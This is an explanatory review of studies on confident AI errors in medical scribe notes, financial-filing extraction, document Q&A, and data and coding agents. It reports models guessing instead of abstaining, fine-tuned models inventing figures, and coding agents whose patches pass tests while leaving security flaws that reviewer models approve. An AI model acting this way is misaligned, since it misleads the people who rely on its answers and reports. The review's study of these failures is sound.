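Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe that 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had included real remarks by mistake or misattributed them. About a third of the rated drafts had at least one problem.

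These physicians had been in the room, so they could notice errors that a transcript would not reveal. But they were volunteers, they rated fewer than 5% of the drafts, and they relied on memory instead of a recording. They probably missed some errors, especially omissions of things they had forgotten.

Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, which they point out is close to Taylor and colleagues' 18%. The similarity is weak evidence that either figure is right, because the strict panel rejected most of the proposed omissions, while the physicians counted anything missing that they would have included themselves.

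### Are physicians' own notes any better?

Physicians make mistakes in their notes too, so an error rate for AI scribes alone can't show whether scribes make records worse. Fox and colleagues had no physician-written notes for comparison, but Palm and colleagues did, for 97 real outpatient visits recorded in October 2024. For each visit, a specialist who had not been present wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Two reviewers then compared it with the scribe's note without knowing which was which.

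The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The 20% is surprisingly high for specialists working directly from a recording. Physicians may have added routine phrases about things nobody said, or the reviewers may have defined hallucination broadly. Because the same reviewers judged both sets, the gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate.

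This result has some credibility because it goes against the interests of Palm and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Suki, the scribe tested. The reviewers still preferred the scribe's note more often than the physician's, by 47% to 39%, and rated the scribe's notes as more thorough but less concise. The study's main weakness is that only one physician in each specialty wrote the comparison notes, so one unusually good or careless writer could shift the results. It also excluded recordings too poor to transcribe.

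In Asgari and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also say their best prompts achieved lower error rates than humans. They base this partly on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note, but that comparison is weaker because different reviewers produced the two sets of figures using different rules.

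The evidence on overall quality is also mixed. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the recordings included difficult conditions such as accented speech, background noise and masks. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, but the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate.

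These scores measure qualities such as organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a well-organised note with a dangerous mistake could still score highly. Physicians who write notes from a recording are also at a disadvantage because they haven't seen the patient, as they would have in the clinic. But a clinician's usual note isn't a perfect standard for judging a scribe either. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that clinicians deliberately leave out some of what was said and add things that nobody said aloud. Comparing a scribe's note with a clinician's can therefore count a correct statement as an error, or count the absence of something nobody said aloud as an omission.

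Current evidence doesn't settle whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians writing their own notes. The best test would be to record visits, have the treating clinicians write their own notes, and score those notes and the AI scribes' notes against the same published standard.

### Errors that could change treatment

Many errors in notes are harmless, such as an irrelevant remark about whether the patient can use a computer. Others could affect the patient's care. In one of Fox and colleagues' chest-pain consultations, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. Another note listed a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it, so staff might not book it.

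Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 confirmed findings (77%) as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. That share doesn't describe scribe errors in general, because the two rounds of filtering had already removed most of the minor ones. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians rated ordinary drafts and found potentially serious errors in 19 of 356 (5.3%). One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the physician's plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error before editing. How many of those errors remained in the signed notes depends on how carefully the physicians checked the drafts.

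Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were much more common overall, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The ratio is approximate because one missing fact can account for several transcript sentences.

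Fox and colleagues' count probably understates omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that the paper cites. The strict reviewers confirmed only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, but 24.6% of those from the search for fabrications. One reason is that the reviewers treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined. A doctor who checks the allergy list before prescribing may miss an allergy mentioned only in the patient's history. Judge models are also poor at detecting omissions.

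## How often do models misreport company records and financial filings?

Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their financial statements. Researchers can therefore check a model's answers against the companies' own data, so there is less dispute about what counts as an error than in law or medicine.

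In one test of ten small models, 15% of the answers that passed every automatic check were wrong. Two leading commercial models misdescribed about 1% to 2% of the figures they took from financial statements, but 17% to 18% of those from reports of fund managers' shareholdings. Most of the wrong figures were real numbers from filings, given with the wrong unit, period or owner.

### Questions about facts that are absent

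One way to measure fabrication is to ask a model about something that doesn't exist. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works at the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used fixed templates to turn it into documents. Because Roig knew everything the documents contained, software could grade the answers without a judge model. Some questions were about an entity that appears in none of the documents, and others were about a detail missing from a particular document. The model should abstain on both.

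The test covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With 32,000 tokens of documents, or roughly 35 pages of an annual report, the best model (GLM 4.5) fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions. The median model fabricated answers to about 25%, and only seven models stayed below 10%. These are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across several settings.

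One of those settings was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Developers often set it to zero for factual work. In Roig's test, models fabricated less at a higher temperature in 48 of 90 comparisons, so zero was no safer. With long inputs, zero also made some models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves.

Fabrication became more common as the documents got longer. The lowest rate rose to 3.19% at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens, or about 220 pages, every model tested had a rate above 10%. The 200,000-token result is weaker than it sounds because Roig tested only 11 models at that length, and they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens.

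The 11 models tested at both lengths provide better evidence. All of them fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, and their median rate rose from 23% to 41%. The increase varied greatly. Qwen3 Next rose from 7% to 10%, while GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 70%, so a low rate at 32,000 tokens doesn't guarantee a low rate at 200,000. The longer test also contained more documents, so the number of similar records may matter as much as the length.

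Roig also found that models that are equally good at finding facts can differ widely in how often they invent them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered 90% to 91% of questions correctly when a single document contained the answer. When the answer was absent, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time, a difference that a test with only answerable questions would have missed.

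These rates apply only to trick questions, which ask for something missing. If one question in twenty is of this kind, the median model would fabricate about 1.25% of all its answers, in addition to any other mistakes. That figure could be much higher if the model is asked for purchase-order numbers on invoices that lack them. Roig's results date from the end of 2025 and include no commercial models.

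### Real figures with the wrong unit or period

Models also misreport figures that are in the document. *LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on whole annual reports of around 100,000 tokens, asking for one figure at a time. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 91.4% of the figures right. Nvidia's Nemotron got only 15% right because it systematically got the scale wrong.

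Results depended heavily on how the figures were requested. When Moslonka and colleagues asked for 31 figures at once in a fixed format, Nemotron improved to 65.5%, but another model, Ministral, fell from 87.9% to 41.4% and filled in many values that were not in the report.

In *Show Your Work* (2026), Nandula, an independent researcher, assembled 1,000 questions on 90 recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages of a report. The model had to return the requested figure, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quote containing the figure. Software then checked that the quote was on the page and that the figure was in the quote.

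The ten models had between 7 billion and 21 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the plain setup, with one attempt and usually no extended reasoning, accuracy on the 875 answerable questions ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%. Across all the setups Nandula tried, 16 to 167 answers per 1,000 were silent confident errors that passed every check and had a genuine quote attached.

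One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model in the plain setup, quoted this line:

> Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145

Brackets mark negative numbers, and the amounts are in millions of dollars. The model answered −2,874, but the correct figure is 3,145. The four columns are most likely the latest quarter, the same quarter a year earlier, and the first nine months of each year. If so, the model gave the 2026 figure instead of the 2025 one. The quote was exact and contained the digits the model gave, so the software accepted an answer that was wrong by about $6 billion.

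In the plain setup, the ten models together gave 944 wrong answers that passed. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. A quote can't expose most scale errors because "in millions" usually appears at the top of a table, not beside each number. For 30 questions, the page with the answer didn't state the scale, but excluding these only lowers the share of scale and unit errors to 54%.

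The models did best on current-period figures from the main financial statements, with 79.2% correct. They got 41.4% right when the number was in a paragraph of text.

The other 125 questions asked for a figure that was not on any of the three pages. The models abstained on 78% to 100% of them. Across all ten models, 73 invented answers still passed every check, meaning each came with a real line containing the number. The totals above exclude these answers, which would count as misgrounding.

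### What retrying and reasoning changed

Nandula tried two ways to improve the results. In the first, the software showed the model which check its answer had failed and let it try once more. In the second, the model used its reasoning mode, writing out intermediate steps before answering.

The table shows six of the ten models. The last column is calculated from Nandula's figures and covers answerable questions only.

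| Model | Wrong but passed, per 1,000 (plain) | After a retry | With reasoning | Share of passing answers that were wrong (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 36 | 16 | 5% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 64 | 72 | 38 | 9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 110 | 111 | 61 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 102 | 124 | no such mode | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 151 | 167 | no such mode | 23% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70 | 70 | no such mode | 32% |

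The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an answer that has passed. Nearly a third of the OLMo answers that passed were wrong. OLMo looks safer than Phi-4 by the count per 1,000 only because so few of its answers passed.

Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it couldn't reduce the number of wrong answers that passed, because only answers that had failed a check were retried. That number rose significantly for four models. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, of which 31 became correct and 16 became wrong answers that passed. Nandula explains that a model can satisfy the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong value.

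Reasoning worked better, reducing these errors by 31% to 56% in the five ranked models that offered it, although the smallest reduction was not statistically significant. But the models generated 8 to 67 times as many tokens with reasoning. Qwen's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% because it often reached its token limit, and 88 of its attempts produced no usable answer.

Nandula had an AI assistant rather than a person check samples of the questions for quality. The answer key came from the companies' own tags, which limits the harm that relying on the assistant could have done. Each model also had only one run in each setup.

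### Leading commercial models on the same filings

The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about SEC filings. Each model wrote search queries, received passages from a collection of 2,163 documents, and produced a short report with citations.

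When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing lists that number as the holding of one firm in the group. The group's total was 2,854,645.

To find such errors, scoring software checked whether each figure's digits and arithmetic matched the source, and whether the figure referred to the right company, item, period, unit and group. Zhu and colleagues call an answer that passes only the first check "right number, wrong account". The table gives the share of scored figures with this error.

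| Type of filing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Fund managers' shareholdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| All | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Claude and GPT copied the digits correctly in about 99% of their figures and DeepSeek in 95%.

The shareholding reports were hardest because the rules for interpreting their numbers are not printed beside them. For example, values are in thousands of dollars in reports filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars in later ones. A group's total also depends on which affiliated firms count as members. When the question asked for a group's combined holding, about 91% of the figures matched the source, but fewer than half described what the question asked about. On questions about a single manager's position, 88% to 100% of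 the figures did.

The search step caused some of these errors. In a separate trial with standard queries, the search returned all the necessary passages for only 57% of questions. A model that receives one firm's row but not the others can't calculate the group's total, though it could say that the total is uncertain. Claude and GPT declined to give about 17% of the requested values, compared with 3% for DeepSeek, which may explain part of their advantage.

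A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the figures and was slightly stricter overall than the software. The analyst rejected 11 of 14 sampled group figures that the software had passed, so the true error rate on group holdings may be higher. The filings contained only nine groups that the researchers could use, so the evidence on groups is limited.

The two studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Nandula gave each model the right page, while Zhu and colleagues made the models search for it. Claude and GPT had low error rates on financial statements despite the harder task, which suggests that leading models make far fewer of these errors on ordinary statements than the small models do. But when leading models fail, they often make the same mistake as the small ones, giving a real number that measures something other than what was asked for.

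Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues say in *FrontierFinance* (2026) that recent models have largely mastered extracting financial data. The results on financial statements support this, but the results on shareholdings don't.

Scores are much lower for open-ended analysis. In the same paper, Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the experts' criteria for investment research. In *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the available points. One question asked whether a software company's adjusted profit was overstated if the cost of developing software counts as a real expense. To answer, an agent has to find the right filing and year, work out what management left out, and subtract the right amount.

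An answer loses as much credit for leaving out a required point as for getting it wrong, so neither score is a hallucination rate. Wang and colleagues also chose questions that were difficult for existing agents. Both teams included people from companies that sell AI to financial firms, and in the test by Zhang and colleagues, their employer's system came first.

Human experts don't get full marks on this kind of work either. In *FrontierFinance*, an unrelated paper with the same title, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had finance professionals grade ten spreadsheet models each from human experts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human experts averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Opus 4.6 61.8%. Both AI systems were good at extracting information from source documents but weaker at building a spreadsheet that someone else could audit. The graders thought one of the human experts' spreadsheets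 needed rebuilding from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

### Dates on cheques

Commercial models can also fail on much shorter documents. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who all work for the insurer John Hancock, asked models to read the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 computer-generated images of cheques. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. Patel and colleagues report that it tended to list every string that looked like a date instead of choosing the right one.

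Two versions of GPT-4.1 made the same mistake less often, getting about 35% of dates wrong. Five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions, including a required date format and worked examples, raised its accuracy on dates by only about two percentage points. GPT-5 had the best overall score of the commercial systems but read all four fields correctly on only 41.7% of the cheques. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors. Real cheques may also be harder or easier to read than generated ones.

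### When extra training makes a model invent figures

Patel and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 cheques, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had learned to copy the date from the right place, and it read all four fields correctly on 88.9% of the test cheques, up from 50.7%.

A smaller version of the same model did almost as well on the test cheques. But when the researchers gave it 400 Indian-style cheques, it gave the date as 06/05/2024 for every one. All the cheques in its training data were from 2024, and the model had apparently learned to produce a typical date instead of reading the one on the cheque. Every answer was a valid date, so a format check alone would have accepted all 400.

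*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports a similar problem with summaries. Li and Liu fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. One learned from about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other also learned from about 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. Each version then summarised 240 passages, a third of them from real annual reports.

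Their software flagged amounts of money as invented in 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of the first fine-tuned version's and 90.8% of the second's. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the second version, which conflicts with its results tables.) Most of the flags on the original model's summaries were false alarms, in which the model had correctly copied an amount from the passage.

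Half the passages contained no amounts, which makes them a cleaner test. The software flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries of these passages, 96.7% of the first fine-tuned version's and 90.0% of the second's. The fine-tuned models were inserting recurring figures they had learned in training. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second version's summaries, whatever the passage was about.

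Practice with calculations therefore didn't teach the model when to leave a number out. To check whether the amount of training caused the invented amounts, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. This copy invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, fewer than either fine-tuned version, partly because it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space.

The study covers one small model and one set of training data, so it doesn't show that financial fine-tuning always has this effect. All the calculation examples required a number, and none showed when to withhold one. The result might have been different if the training data had included passages without figures and summaries that left figures out.

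## Why do confident errors pass through a workflow without a signal?

Confident errors often begin with a guess. Most tests of language models give no credit for declining to answer, so training models to score well encourages them to guess. The surrounding software mostly checks that each step finished and that its output has the right format, and a wrong answer can pass both checks.

### Why models guess

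In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Errors like this begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors are unavoidable at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. They compare generating statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this sorts badly, the model must assign too much probability to invalid statements, so it will sometimes generate them. The error rate in generation is roughly at least twice the error rate in sorting.

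Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to models whose probabilities fit the training text well. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the text very badly.

Later training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the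 researchers examined used this kind of right-or-wrong grading.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and a blank earns none, so the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would match a threshold of two thirds.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer.

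The furniture retailer could base the threshold on its own costs. If fixing a wrong purchase-order number costs nine times what a correct one saves, the model should leave the field empty unless it is more than 90% confident.

Kalai and colleagues establish an incentive to guess, but they don't measure how much of models' guessing it explains. They also didn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and developers like OpenAI can reward abstention in their own training regardless of how public benchmarks score it.

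According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so their ratings, like right-or-wrong grading, can reward fabrication. Retrieval helps when it finds the answer, but when it doesn't, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

Models often have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But this uncertainty may not appear in the answer, so a date with a 60% chance of being right can look the same as one with a 99% chance.

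### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. In autumn 2026, the guessing rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its high effort setting, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it second among all models for accuracy on the same test.

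A rate of 59% doesn't mean that Astra got 59% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers as a percentage of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have got about 12% wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't answer correctly gives a guessing rate of about 57%. A model that answered only 40% correctly and guessed wrongly on a fifth of the rest would also get 12% of all questions wrong, but its guessing rate would be 20%.

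A low guessing rate can therefore go with very little knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. But the guessing rate is the more useful figure for predicting silent errors, because it measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of a warning. Astra admitted ignorance on at most 41% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and that figure includes some partial answers.

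The hallucination rate also depends on the model's settings (Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort) and on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 51% in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within about three hours (Fortune, 2026). The two organisations were clearly measuring different things. Artificial Analysis also removed easy questions from its test in October, so GPT-6 Astra's 51% can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

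The range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. Some benchmarks now reward them for reducing guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it gave much the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. The company's main index now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses a weight of 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

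### From a malformed character to a false industry report

The false "platform crisis" in Wu's personal-assistant system began in the software around the model, with one malformed character. Every night, the system searched about 290 saved notes for themes worth reporting. It first had a model summarise batches of notes, and then had a model look for connections among the summaries. On the night in question, this happened:

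1. Text copied from the web contained a character that the software couldn't encode.
2. The program preparing the request to the model failed partway through writing it, and sent a truncated request.
3. The service that passes requests to the model rejected this one with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed the message to the same output channel that the next program read for results. That program saved the error message as a summary of the notes.
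5. The model received a set of these error messages, with instructions to find connections among them. It wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as the usual digest.

The third step produced a clear error signal, but the signal disappeared at the fourth, when the software began treating an error message as data. From then on, every program received the kind of input it expected and finished normally. Wu's most important repair was to send log messages to a separate error channel, which took a few characters of code. Removing only the malformed character would have left the system vulnerable to the same failure at the next error message.

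Wu documents three other fabrications. In one, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In another, the model saw a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and announced a software release that had never happened. The papers were real, but the context window contained no explanation of why they were there.

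The remaining fabrication came from a backup program rather than a model. When the model failed to produce a weekly review, the program filled the space with leftover headings and recorded the model as the author.

### Twenty-two silent incidents

These four cases are among 22 silent incidents that Wu recorded between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used models from eight providers. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

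| Class | Incidents | How the error stayed hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1 | Code that worked in development behaved differently on the live machine | A monitoring script stopped working for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The code expected a file layout or format that the live system didn't have | A program couldn't find a settings file and ran without its filter for five days |
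| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Software dropped an error or removed the explanation | "Bad Gateway" was all that remained of a message about a used-up quota |
| Fabrication | 4 | Bad material in the context window became fluent false text | The Hugging Face crisis |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Somebody forgot a deployment step, or the diagnostic tool itself failed | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

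Wu reports that the silences lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. Neither the shortest nor the longest case in that range was a fabrication. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved notes in a file whose name had a special meaning for the system. The file's contents switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code for "nothing to report". Another program removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies.

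A backup failed silently for 60 days because the operating system was denying scheduled jobs access to an external drive. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, and their empty output looked like a finding that nothing was wrong.

People noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and thinking, for example, "this digest looks shallow". The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks reported no problem during most of the incidents, partly because Wu counted only failures that the checks had missed. An audit of 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks Wu added afterwards would block a repeat of 13.

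The study covers one system with one human operator, so its percentages don't describe other organisations. An unusually attentive user may also explain the 70%. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents together without an independent coder, and Claude drafted the paper. The study omits failures that nobody had discovered by the time it ended, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. It is still strong evidence about how warnings of errors get lost, because it traces each error through the software and Wu has published the full incident reports.

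### Queries that run and patches that pass

In other workflows, the model writes a program that appears correct because it runs. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 turn 100 questions about databases into queries, under three versions of the instructions. Between 82% and 84% of the queries ran, but only 20% to 24% gave the right answer. So 71% to 76% of the queries that ran were wrong but returned a result without an error message.

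A right answer didn't guarantee a sound query either. The researchers checked each query against a reference query for differences such as a missing filter or the wrong kind of total. Of the 66 right answers across the three versions, 35 came from queries that failed this check. For example, a query that should exclude trial accounts but doesn't can still give the right total in a month with no trial accounts, but it will give a wrong total once the company adds some.

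These rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The test used one small model with deliberately simple instructions. The checking software also sometimes rejected a valid query because it was written differently from the reference, so some of the 35 queries were probably valid. The gap between queries that ran and queries that gave the right answer doesn't depend on that check.

Agents that write code have a similar problem with security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems 150 security-related programming tasks and obtained 1,030 usable records of the agents' work. They looked for code that ran and passed the available functional tests but was insecure. Software flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170, including 22 of critical severity.

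In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the program passed.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection or kept a dangerous function. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a protection that an attacker could get around. Bai and colleagues point out that a benchmark based on passing tests would count all 170 as successes. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of this type, is one of the nine benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' list that use right-or-wrong grading.

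Four of the seven systems divided the work among models with different roles. In one task that involved opening files, the planning model wrote a plan that didn't restrict users to a safe folder. The coding model followed the plan, and the reviewing model approved the result because the requested features worked. Reviewing models rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. But the researchers looked only at finished code, so the 170 confirmed cases exclude any weakness that a reviewer caught and had fixed. The study therefore can't show what share of weaknesses these reviewers catch.

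The 170 cases are 16.5% of the records, but that isn't a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular weaknesses. All seven systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and all the tasks were in Python. Unlike Wu, Bai and colleagues had a second person independently label a sample of cases, and the two sets of labels agreed substantially.

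### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process an invoice and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and nothing corrects them, the share of runs with no errors is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

A third of the runs therefore contain at least one error. If each step were right 99% of the time, 82% of runs would be error-free, and at 95% only 36% would be. For 95% of runs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

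Steps in real workflows don't fail independently. Their errors tend to cluster, as with the legal answers, so more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts. Bai and colleagues found this clustering by task. On 26 of their tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of weakness, and these tasks accounted for 107 of the 170 cases. One mistake can also cause others, as when a wrong currency enters the context window and every later step uses it, but this only adds errors to runs that already have one, so the share of error-free runs stays the same.

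Correction has a larger effect. If the workflow caught and fixed half of the errors at each step, the success rate per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and the share of clean runs from 67% to 82%. But a workflow can only correct the errors it detects. A harness can retry a payment request that crashes, but a request for €48,000 that should have been for 48,000 kroner runs normally and doesn't trigger a retry.

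## Which automatic checks catch confident errors?

A check is most useful when it brings in evidence the model didn't have and when ordinary code, not the model, acts on the result. Dip and colleagues tested this on agents that queried a faulty database. Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% when the harness tested each count with further queries and withheld the counts that failed. With a second model reviewing the same database responses but no further queries, about 71% of answers were still wrong.

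The common checks differ in the evidence they add. The table shows each one applied to the lamp invoice, where the model misread 48,000 kroner as 48,000 euros.

| Check | Evidence it adds | Would it catch the wrong currency? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a value or quote to the source | The text of the document | No, because "48,000" and "euros" both appear on the page |
| Arithmetic and cross-field rules | How the figures relate to each other | No, because the sums work in any currency |
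| Confidence score | Results on similar documents in the past | Possibly, because the currency came from an unusual place on the page |
| Judge model | Another model's reading of the document | Possibly |
| Agreement between models | Several models' readings of the document | Only if at least one of them reads kroner |
| Queries to another system | Data from outside the document | Yes, if the software compares the currency with the order |

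### Matching values to the document

The simplest check searches the source for whatever the model's output attributes to it. This catches invented material, but in Nandula's test on company filings it missed wrong figures that came with genuine quotes.

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for exact and near matches to an answer's values in the source and checks that related figures add up. They ran it on 2,700 model answers in which people had already marked the hallucinations. They report its AUROC, which here is the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a worse score than a sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.640 overall and 0.667 on texts written from structured records. It was below 0.58 on summaries and answers to questions, because free text has fewer values to look up.

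Arithmetic checks catch errors that make the numbers inconsistent. If a model misreads an invoice total of €1,234.56 as €1,243.56, the line items no longer add up to the total. But if it mistakes the delivery date for the invoice date, the numbers still add up and the date is valid, so neither an arithmetic check nor a date-validity check catches the error.

### Confidence scores and the share of fields approved

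A company can automatically approve the values a model extracts from documents when their confidence score is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. Banks call this straight-through processing. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it at the Singapore bank OCBC on three public collections of documents, including 500 real invoices. Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted fields such as the issue date and the total. On the real invoices, only 52% to 54% of the extracted values matched the answer key.

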